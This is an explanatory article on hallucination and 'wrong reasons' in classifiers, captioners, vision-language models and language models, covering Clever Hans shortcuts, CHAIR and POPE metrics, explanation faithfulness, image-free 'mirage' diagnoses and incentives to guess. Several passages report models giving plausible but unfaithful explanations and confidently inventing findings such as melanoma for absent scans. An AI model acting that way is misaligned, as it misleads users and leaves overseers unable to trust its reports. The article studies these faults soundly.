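# Hallucinated elements and wrong reasons in AI systems: how they are detected and how people respond

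## What hallucinated elements and wrong reasons are

Hallucinated elements and wrong reasons are faults of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from examples. These systems include classifiers, which assign labels from a fixed list to an input; language models, which produce text; and vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in words. A *hallucinated element* is an object, fact or finding that a system reports but that neither its input nor the facts support, such as a fracture in the description of an X-ray of an intact bone.

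"Wrong reasons" covers two further faults. A system can reach a correct answer from irrelevant evidence. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites neural networks that recognised pneumonia by the metal tokens on chest X-rays from different hospitals. A system can also give reasons it did not use, as a model would if it relied on the token but wrote that it had found clouding in the left lung.

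These faults call for different checks. A reviewer can find a hallucinated element by comparing the output with the input or with the facts. That comparison won't reveal that a correct answer rests on irrelevant evidence, and it does little to expose a misleading explanation, because the clouding the explanation cites may really be there. To detect either of these two faults, someone has to find out what determined the output.

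### Reporting something that is absent

A classifier only scores the labels on its list, so the closest it comes to hallucinating is giving a high score to a label whose object is not in the picture. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination In Object Detection*, measured this on 10,000 photographs of bicycles, in which annotators had marked each of 22 parts as intact, damaged, absent or occluded (hidden from view). An image classifier reported 91% of the parts that were present, but also 32% of those that were missing. Among object detectors, which draw a box around each thing they find, Faster RCNN also reported 32% of the missing parts, YOLOv3 77% and RetinaNet 79%. Some of the boxes for missing parts were roughly where the part would have been. The bicycles all stand in a similar pose, so the rest of the frame shows where a saddle or wheel should be, but the experiment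 did not establish that this was the cause.

The figures may overstate how often detectors report parts that are not there, because Kayhan and colleagues counted occluded parts as missing. About two in five of the parts counted as missing in the collection were only hidden, such as a bicycle saddle under a plastic bag. The comparison between detectors is still useful, because Faster RCNN and RetinaNet scored similarly on the standard measure of object detection. That measure left out the missing parts, so it could not show how often a detector reports them.

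Because a language model composes its output freely, a hallucinated element can be anything that words can express. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucination, in which the output contradicts its source, from *extrinsic* hallucination, in which the output cannot be confirmed from the source. If a model summarises an article about a company founded in 1998, giving the year as 1989 is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding where the founder went to university, which the article doesn't mention, is an extrinsic one. The addition may be true, so extrinsic hallucination is a wider class than hallucinated elements, which are unsupported by the facts as well as by the source. When there is no source document, as when a user asks a general knowledge question, the output can only be checked against the facts.

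Vision-language models fall between these cases because they generate free-form text about a picture, sometimes even when nobody has supplied one. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) therefore uses "object hallucination" for the prediction of non-existent or incorrect objects in both detection and captioning.

### The dispute over the word

In computer vision, "hallucination" long referred to a useful technique, filling in detail in a low-resolution image. Critics of its current use for AI errors mainly object that it likens a machine to a disturbed mind. In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, whereas a language model perceives nothing and has merely made a prediction error. He thinks the metaphor makes an ordinary technical failure seem mysterious,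 encourages the public to picture a human-like mind, and shifts blame from developers to the machine.

Marwala's suggested replacements include "data-driven fabrication", "factual inconsistency" and "model confabulation". In psychology, confabulation means filling gaps in memory with false material, without intent to deceive. The term suits a system that writes better than "hallucination" does, because it describes a fault in telling rather than in seeing. But it also comes from the study of human minds, so his objection still partly applies. "Hallucination" remains common in the technical literature, and the phrase "hallucinated element" at least describes the output rather than the machine.

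### Right answers from irrelevant evidence

The best-known case of right answers based on irrelevant evidence is a horse named Hans. He belonged to a Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, and answered arithmetic questions by tapping a forefoot. In September 1904, a commission of inquiry found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he then tested the horse in large blinders, with the questioner sometimes in view and sometimes not. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% of 35 trials when he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

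In 39 of 108 earlier trials with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones without sight, which made it appear that the horse didn't need visual cues.

The sign was a movement of the questioner's head. Questioners bent slightly forward to watch Hans's hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the expected number, they gave a tiny, involuntary upward jerk, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by controlling the movement. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but held still until 14, Hans tapped 14.

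In machine learning, a *spurious correlation* is a statistical link in the training data between a label and a feature that is not part of what makes the label correct. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines both terms formally. Some subset of the available input features, F<sub>relevant</sub>, solves the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside F<sub>relevant</sub> is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when the model bases its decision on such a feature.

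Their running example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds are found on water more often, so the link between background and label exists in the world. Another link might exist only in the image collection, for instance if one photographer had signed all the waterbird pictures and nobody had signed the others. Both links are spurious because the task is to judge the bird. If the task were to judge the habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would not. People who know the task therefore have to decide which features are relevant. The evidence they say a correct decision should be based on is called the *expected reasons*, and it can be recorded as an image region, a text passage or a list of concepts. For the bird classifier, an outline drawn around the bird would be enough.

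Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a shortcut of this kind in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects and animals in 20 categories. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small patches of an image. The two performed almost equally well on the category "horse". In the preprint, average precision, a score for ranking pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

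They reached these scores in different ways. The network relied mostly on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's tag. In many other pictures it relied on the hurdles of a show-jumping course. Nobody had noticed the tag for almost a decade, and a clustering method later found the same pattern across the whole set of horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". The shortcut had produced a hallucinated element, which shows that one fault can cause the other even though the two are distinct.

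### Why accuracy does not reveal the reason

An answer can be right or wrong, and so can the reason behind it, which gives four combinations.

| | Reason is relevant | Reason is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | The network labels a picture "horse" because of the horse and rider | The Fisher vector classifier labels a picture "horse" because of the tag |
| **Answer is wrong** | A model bases its decision on the animal, which is a mule, and labels it "horse" | The Fisher vector classifier labels a car "horse" because of the tag |

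Accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct labels. It distinguishes the upper row of the table from the lower, but not the columns. Irrelevant reasons often still lead to correct answers when the test data are similar to the training data. Developers usually hold back part of one collection for testing, so the test pictures contain the same spurious correlations as the training pictures.

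Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test photographs show a bird against its usual background and 50 do not. A rule that labels every bird in front of water a waterbird and every other bird a landbird will score 95%, and so will a model that judges the bird itself and is wrong 5% of the time. They differ sharply on the 50 unusual photographs, where the background rule gets none right and the other model should get 47 or 48. *Worst-group accuracy* captures this difference by measuring accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, usually the one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so the background rule scores zero.

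That remedy requires some unusual cases to exist. Ye and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a spurious correlation, which says the irrelevant attribute must occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious, so its strength should not decide the matter. For example, if every waterbird in a collection had water behind it and no landbird did, no subgroup would expose the background rule, and a tester would need new or altered pictures.

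Models can also score well on text tasks without the intended skill. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* reports that cues in the earlier turns of a conversation were enough to guess up to 84% of the answers in one question-answering task. In another task, a program must decide whether one sentence follows from a second, contradicts it or does neither. A program given only one of the two sentences still did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. A later review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists shortcuts that researchers have found, including hospital identifiers in medical imaging and patterns in the wording of prompts for large language models.

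### Explanations and whether they are faithful

If the score cannot reveal the reason, an explanation might. An *attribution map* gives each part of the input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output. The map that Lapuschkin and colleagues drew for the horse classifier, for instance, was brightest over the photographer's tag. Their method divides the output f(x) among the d pixels or other features of the input, so that the scores R<sub>p</sub> add up to it:

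R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>d</sub> = f(x)

A *written explanation* consists of the reasons a language model gives in words, such as "the applicant's income is too low for this loan". It includes the model's visible step-by-step reasoning.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the model's output, so the loan explanation is faithful if income decided the outcome. *Plausibility* is how right an explanation looks to people, so the loan explanation would remain plausible even if the applicant's postcode had decided the outcome. The more plausible explanation can be the less faithful one. For the tagged horse, a map centred on the corner looks absurd but is more useful than one centred on the animal, which would look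 sensible and hide the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge could still overrule the model, but would be weighing reasons that had played no part in the prediction. *Human oversight*, the arrangement by which people can understand, question, override or stop an AI system, would then be only nominal. Explanations can also help people decide well without being faithful. In another of their invented cases, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do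 with how the system worked.

Researchers who study hallucination often use "faithful" in a second sense, to describe an output that agrees with the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this double meaning as a source of confusion. It is clearer to call an output *unsupported* when it doesn't agree with the input, and to use *unfaithful* only for explanations.

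People cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they do not know the model's reasons independently. One way to test it is a *counterfactual edit*, a change to one feature of the input to see whether the output changes. Cutting the tag out of the horse picture was one such edit. Adding the tag to the car picture is a useful second test, because the cut might have spoiled the horse picture in some other way. Pfungst used the same logic when he deliberately did not straighten up at 13.

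Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies what it explains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed measure of faithfulness and that most evaluations of language models' explanations of their own answers concentrated on plausibility.

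Some detectors examine the model's internal state instead of its words. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. For example, a probe might estimate whether the claim the model is writing is false. Probes and other detectors are usually measured by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 that compares a false summary with an accurate one will score the false one higher 80% of the time.

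AUROC does not depend on how common faults are, but the number of false alarms does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 summaries are false, and a detector catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the accurate ones. A reviewer would receive 1,070 flagged summaries, 990 of them accurate.

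## How models come to report things that are not there

A model can report something that is not there because it relies on a shortcut, as when a classifier labeled a sports car "horse" because of a photographer's tag in the image. Classifiers can be misled by stray pixels, captioning systems by the other objects in a scene, vision-language models by the wording of a question, and language models by how familiar a name is.

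### Classifiers that are confident about scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, measured how little of a picture a classifier needs to be confident. They masked pixels in batches, starting with those that seemed least important, to find a small set of pixels that kept the classifier's confidence above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories, neural networks stayed confident with 95% of the picture masked. People could not recognise anything in the remaining pixels, about 51 of 1,024.

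Carter and colleagues called this *overinterpretation*, because the classifier finds strong evidence for a label in a pattern that means nothing to people. It differs from an adversarial attack, in which someone alters pixels to force an error, because the remaining pixels here were unchanged from the original photograph.

Networks trained only on such subsets of pixels still reached high accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, pixels near the border of the picture were enough for both training and testing. Within each collection, these pixels therefore did predict the labels, so a test on pictures from the same collection could not reveal that a classifier relied on them. A classifier that needs so few pixels to report a frog may also report one in a picture without a frog if a similar pattern occurs there.

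### Captions that supply the usual object

A captioning system writes a sentence as well as analysing a picture, so the habits of language can also lead it astray. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure of such errors called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It compares the objects named in a caption with those that people recorded for the same picture, and it covers 80 common kinds of object. There are two versions:

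CHAIR<sub>i</sub> = number of hallucinated objects ÷ number of all objects mentioned

CHAIR<sub>s</sub> = number of sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ number of all sentences

Suppose a system writes "A person on a chair with a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse", and the picture shows everything except the mouse. One of the five named objects is absent, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/5, or 20%. The only sentence contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 100%. If the system then writes nine accurate captions that each name five objects, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> falls to 1/50, or 2%, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> to 1/10, or 10%. A system can improve both scores by naming fewer objects, so the scores are most useful for comparing captions of similar length.

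The missing mouse probably came from the training captions. A captioning system chooses each word using both the picture and the words it has already written. If most training captions that mention a laptop and a keyboard also mention a mouse, "mouse" becomes a likely next word even when the picture doesn't show one. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by comparing the systems' mistakes with the predictions of a language model that had no access to the picture. The systems that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that were closer to the language model's predictions. Systems that scored best on the usual measures of caption quality did not always hallucinate less, because these measures reward similarity to captions written by people, and a plausible extra object lowers the score only slightly.

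Newer models show the same tendency. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, examined the scores that a vision-language model gave to possible next words while it captioned a photograph of a person, a bed and a remote control. Among objects not in the photograph, the model gave higher scores to those that often occur alongside the objects that were there, such as "TV" and "laptop", which often go with a remote control.

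Captioning systems can also infer a person's gender partly from the surroundings, as Hendricks, Burns and colleagues found in *Women also Snowboard* (2018). One system described a woman at a desk as "a man" with a laptop. It correctly wrote "man" for a tennis player in another picture, but relied on the racquet rather than on the person. Captioning systems can also exaggerate an imbalance in their training data. Hendricks and colleagues give the example of a word that occurs in 60% of training sentences but might appear in 70% of the sentences the system writes.

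### Yes/no tests with objects removed

CHAIR scores depend on which objects a model mentions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test made up of yes-or-no questions about one object at a time, such as "Is there a bottle in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the picture. The rest are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often occur alongside the objects in the picture. Models generally did worst on the last group, as the co-occurrence explanation predicts. Several early models answered "yes" to nearly every question, so they were right about nearly all the present objects and wrong about nearly all the absent ones.

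Li, Zhou and colleagues followed this with POPEv2, which asks about an object that has been removed from a picture instead of one that was never there. They took 500 photographs from a collection widely used to train vision-language models and covered one object in each with a black patch. They then asked models the same yes/no question about the original and the altered picture.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), correctly answered "yes" for 95.4% of the original pictures but correctly answered "no" for only 49% of the masked ones. Most of the other models answered correctly for fewer than 70% of the masked pictures. In the Qwen2-VL family, accuracy on the masked pictures fell as model size increased, from 94.2% for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, to 77.8% for the 7-billion version and 64.2% for the 72-billion version.

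Covering an object with a black patch is an imperfect way to remove it from an image, because a viewer may reasonably guess what is behind the patch. If the patch covers the space between a keyboard and the edge of a desk, a model that answers "yes, a mouse" could be guessing about a hidden object. The low scores may therefore overstate how often the models would report an object that was never in the scene.

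Li and colleagues also looked for where in the model the error arises. They trained probes on the activations for ordinary pictures and tested them on the masked ones. Even at the model's last internal layer, the probes were right about whether the object was present about 95% of the time, whereas the model's own answers were right about 81% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the fault lies mainly in the final component, which converts the activations into scores for words. The gap shows that the information was available, but it doesn't prove that the final component alone is at fault. A probe trained to answer a single question may be better at extracting that information than a component that must choose among all possible words.

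### Questions that contain the error

Sometimes the user's request mentions an object that is not there. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) studied requests that overstate a number, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. They tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. They tested each model only on pictures whose objects it had counted correctly when asked directly, so wrong answers to the misleading requests were unlikely to be simple counting errors.

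With two to four objects in the picture, the models usually gave the true number, but they repeated the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases. The size of the exaggeration then hardly mattered, and models described 59 cats in a picture of nine. Even without a misleading request, the models gave the correct count a lower probability when there were more objects, though this correlation was moderate in two of the models and weak in LLaVA-OneVision. Rudman and colleagues therefore suggest that a model relies more on the wording of the request when the visual evidence leaves it less certain.

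To find the cause, Rudman and colleagues examined the models' *attention heads*. These small components pass information from one part of the input to another, for example from a word in the request to the word the model is about to write. The researchers disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, a procedure called *mean ablation*, and recorded how often the model switched from the false number to the true one. They then disabled the most influential heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

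| Share of responses to the misleading request | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, no heads disabled | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| False number, random heads disabled | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| False number, selected heads disabled | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, no heads disabled | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, selected heads disabled | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

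In the control, disabling random heads made only a small difference, so the effect came from the selected heads and not from the disruption that disabling any part of a network might cause. The models could still count. Accuracy on the direct question rose by about 4 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about 1 point in the others. POPE scores stayed the same or rose by 1 point.

Disabling the same heads also made the models less likely to accept a false colour in a request, such as "Describe the purple banana". The share of responses that accepted it fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. So the heads affect more than counting, although in Janus-Pro they account for only part of the tendency to accept false colours.

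Many of the heads involved in this copying are in the earliest layers of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL process images with different components but use the same underlying language model, and five of their ten most influential heads are the same, including the top two. Rudman and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the copying comes mostly from the language model rather than from the parts that process the image. They caution that the results may not carry over to much larger models.

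A related study of spontaneous errors also points to the language model. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) removed individual attention heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B to see which ones made hallucinated words more likely. The 20 most influential heads gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.5 times for the 20 least influential. The most influential heads also had attention patterns closer to those of the language model LLaVA-1.5 was built from. They were mainly in the middle and upper layers, whereas the heads that copied a false number were mostly in the early layers. The location may therefore depend on the model and the kind of error.

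### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A vision-language model can also describe a picture when there is none. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a *mirage* as a description of an image that nobody provided, with no sign of uncertainty and no statement that the model is assuming anything. For their test, Phantom-0, they wrote 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories and sent them to models without any image. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these. GPT-5 also judged the responses, including its own, and counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

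All of the models confidently described non-existent images, over 60% of the time on average across the categories. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most of the models described images that were not there 90% to 100% of the time. The models did this less often in the companies' own chat applications than when software accessed them directly, but the words "Number of attachments: 1" were enough to make them do it in the applications too.

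Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, with a note saying that one image was attached when none was. "Normal" was one of the frequent answers, but the model gave diagnoses of disease considerably more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload failed in a clinic, the doctor might receive a convincing report with no indication that the model had not received the scan.

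#### Benchmark scores without the pictures

A mirage does not always lead to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the visual material. For individual benchmarks, the figure ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

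These percentages are not corrected for lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 76% of questions correctly with pictures and 48% (829 of 1,730) without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But random choice among the four options would give 25%. GPT-5.1 scored 51 points above chance with pictures and 23 points above it without them, so it kept about 45% of its above-chance accuracy, which is less than 63% but still substantial.

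Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored every large vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to visual findings and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

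The result shows that ReXVQA questions contain enough textual cues for a high score without any radiology, and that a convincing written explanation is not evidence that the model used a picture. It does not mean that the model could read X-rays better than a radiologist, because the model had trained on questions from the same benchmark and could learn which answers tended to go with which wording. The radiologists had no comparable practice.

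When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They infer that when the model proceeds as if an image were present, it draws on cues that it does not use when openly guessing. They did not examine the model's internal workings, and they acknowledge that the explanation needs further testing.

Asadi and colleagues also propose cleaning benchmarks by discarding every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The procedure partly explains this low score, because it removes questions that a model guessed correctly and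 keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. As they say, the cleaned scores are suitable for comparing those models, but not as absolute measures.

#### Tests on later models

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, repeated part of the medical experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests mentioned an attached image, although none was attached, and described the patient by age, sex and race. Vohra used 12 such descriptions for each of three kinds of image and ran each of the 36 combinations 100 times on each model.

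GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses in all 36 combinations and Claude Opus 4.7 in six. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did so, with its highest rate, about 6%, for a chest X-ray with no patient description. Claude Opus 4.7 always declined to diagnose a "skin mole" without a patient description, but returned melanoma in 94% of runs when the patient was described as a 65-year-old white man. Changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" stopped this. When Vohra made the same change in one of the requests to GPT-5.4, the model's most common diagnosis stayed the same. A test with a single wording can therefore make one model look safe and still be accurate for another.

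In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the separate diagnosis field. Software that read only that field would have passed on the diagnosis without the warning. The results suggest that some newer models decline more often, but they cannot be used to calculate an improvement because Vohra used different requests from Phantom-0 and required answers in a fixed format.

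Open models vary just as much. In a test without images, *OneScene-Bench* (2026) recorded no refusals from Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B or LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about the number of objects. A model may therefore recognise that an image is missing when asked one type of question but not another.

#### Why training permits mirages

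Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the fault to the way developers train these models. Training presents an image, a question and an answer, and adjusts the model to make the answer more probable. The *loss* measures how far the model falls short. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images, and show that the difference in their average loss is

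L<sub>text only</sub> − L<sub>best</sub> = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V provides about the answer A once the question Q is known. If nearly every training question about the colour of a banana has the answer "yellow", the image adds almost no information, and a model can ignore it with almost no penalty.

Training also contains no questions with a blank or unrelated image, so the loss does not depend on how a model responds to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model given such an image answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany the question. This would help explain the invented diseases, since people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something abnormal.

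Experiments by Ahmed and colleagues support the argument. The ten open models they tested gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of questions with blank or wrong images. These rates are probably too high, because the automated judge also flagged many responses that human reviewers considered acceptable, but the comparison between training methods is still informative. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions with the correct images, its rate rose from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response, reduced the rate to zero for blank images but left it at 92% for wrong images, whether or not these were of the same kind as the correct image.

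Including all of these cases lowered the overall rate to 6%. But the model also declined 22% of questions that came with the right image, so the training had made it more cautious in general as well as better at noticing missing evidence.

#### Two possible kinds of mirage

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that mirages have two causes. A model may answer using only patterns in the question's text, or it may form an internal representation of a nonexistent image and answer from that. If they are right, removing textual cues from training data would help only with the first.

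Researchers looked for evidence of mirage-like responses in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while an image was present. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it could not answer without the image. To keep the wording of the question from giving away the label, they paired slightly different phrasings of the same question that led to opposite labels. On radiology questions, simple probes of the models' main internal pathway identified the label correctly 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that used only the text of the responses was correct 59% to 62% of the time.

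Probes that compared the activations with and without the image reached 96% to 97%. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because the labels also came from comparing responses with and without the image.

The probes worked better on radiology questions than on two other sets. Ben-Levi and colleagues also calculated how much the text of a question changed Ovis2.5-2B's probability of the correct answer. On average, the text raised that probability in the other two sets but lowered it in radiology. They therefore suspect that radiology mirages come mostly from imagined images, but present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

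### Why language models guess

Training can also lead text-only models to answer rather than admit ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage of training would lead a model to make some false statements even if every sentence in the training data were true. This stage produces a *base model*, which has learned to reproduce the distribution of its training text.

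Their argument links writing to a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. In the test, half of the examples are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are random picks from E. Any base model can serve as a classifier for this test: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. If err<sub>class</sub> is that classifier's error rate and err<sub>gen</sub> is the rate at which the model generates errors, then

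err<sub>gen</sub> ≥ 2 × err<sub>class</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures a form of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their true share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small in a base model, because ordinary training tends to correct such differences.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model generates errors. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model must then spread the missing probability over the other rejected statements, and most of it must go to errors when errors far outnumber valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because each kind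 of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

For example, ignoring leap years, a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the model's rate of generating wrong birthdays must be at least 19.7% minus δ. A model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from a pattern, so it can only have learned the date from a mention in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts appearing exactly once in the training data is an approximate lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong.

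The bound assumes a calibrated model, so it does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, but it would not be calibrated, because it would write "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Developers can push a model toward this behavior in later stages of training, so Kalai and colleagues also needed to explain why confident errors remain after those stages.

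One proposed explanation for why models make things up is the way benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

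Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 1.8 points on average. The arithmetic shows that present marking rewards guessing, but empirical evidence is needed to determine how much of the hallucination in finished products this causes.

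### Internal features that suppress refusal

A model that has learned to decline still needs a way to tell which questions it can answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one using a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's activations into many *features* that each tend to respond to a particular kind of input. Across categories such as athletes and films, they found features that responded to names the model could recall facts about, and others that responded to unfamiliar names.

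Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features to see whether they affected the answers. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model refuse questions about well-known subjects, while strengthening the "known" ones made it invent details about unfamiliar subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from a base model but had the same effect in the version trained for conversation. Later training had apparently connected refusal to an existing mechanism for recognising names.

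*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) described a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appeared to refuse by default. Features associated with "can't answer" were active for ordinary questions, and a familiar name activated "known entity" features that suppressed them. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, this suppression let the model answer correctly. The model declined to answer about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but when the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features, it claimed that he played chess.

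The same thing can happen without interference when a model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name activated the "known" features strongly enough to suppress refusal, even though the model could not recall his papers. When they weakened those features, the model became more likely to respond that it could not answer.

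## Detecting false or unsupported content in language-model output

If a language model attributes to Andrej Karpathy a paper he never wrote, the simplest way for a user to detect the error is to look up the title. The user could also ask the question again a few times and see whether the title changes. Someone with access to the model's activations could examine them for signs of a false statement. Researchers have automated all three approaches, which differ greatly in the resources they require and the errors they miss.

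### Checking each claim against a source

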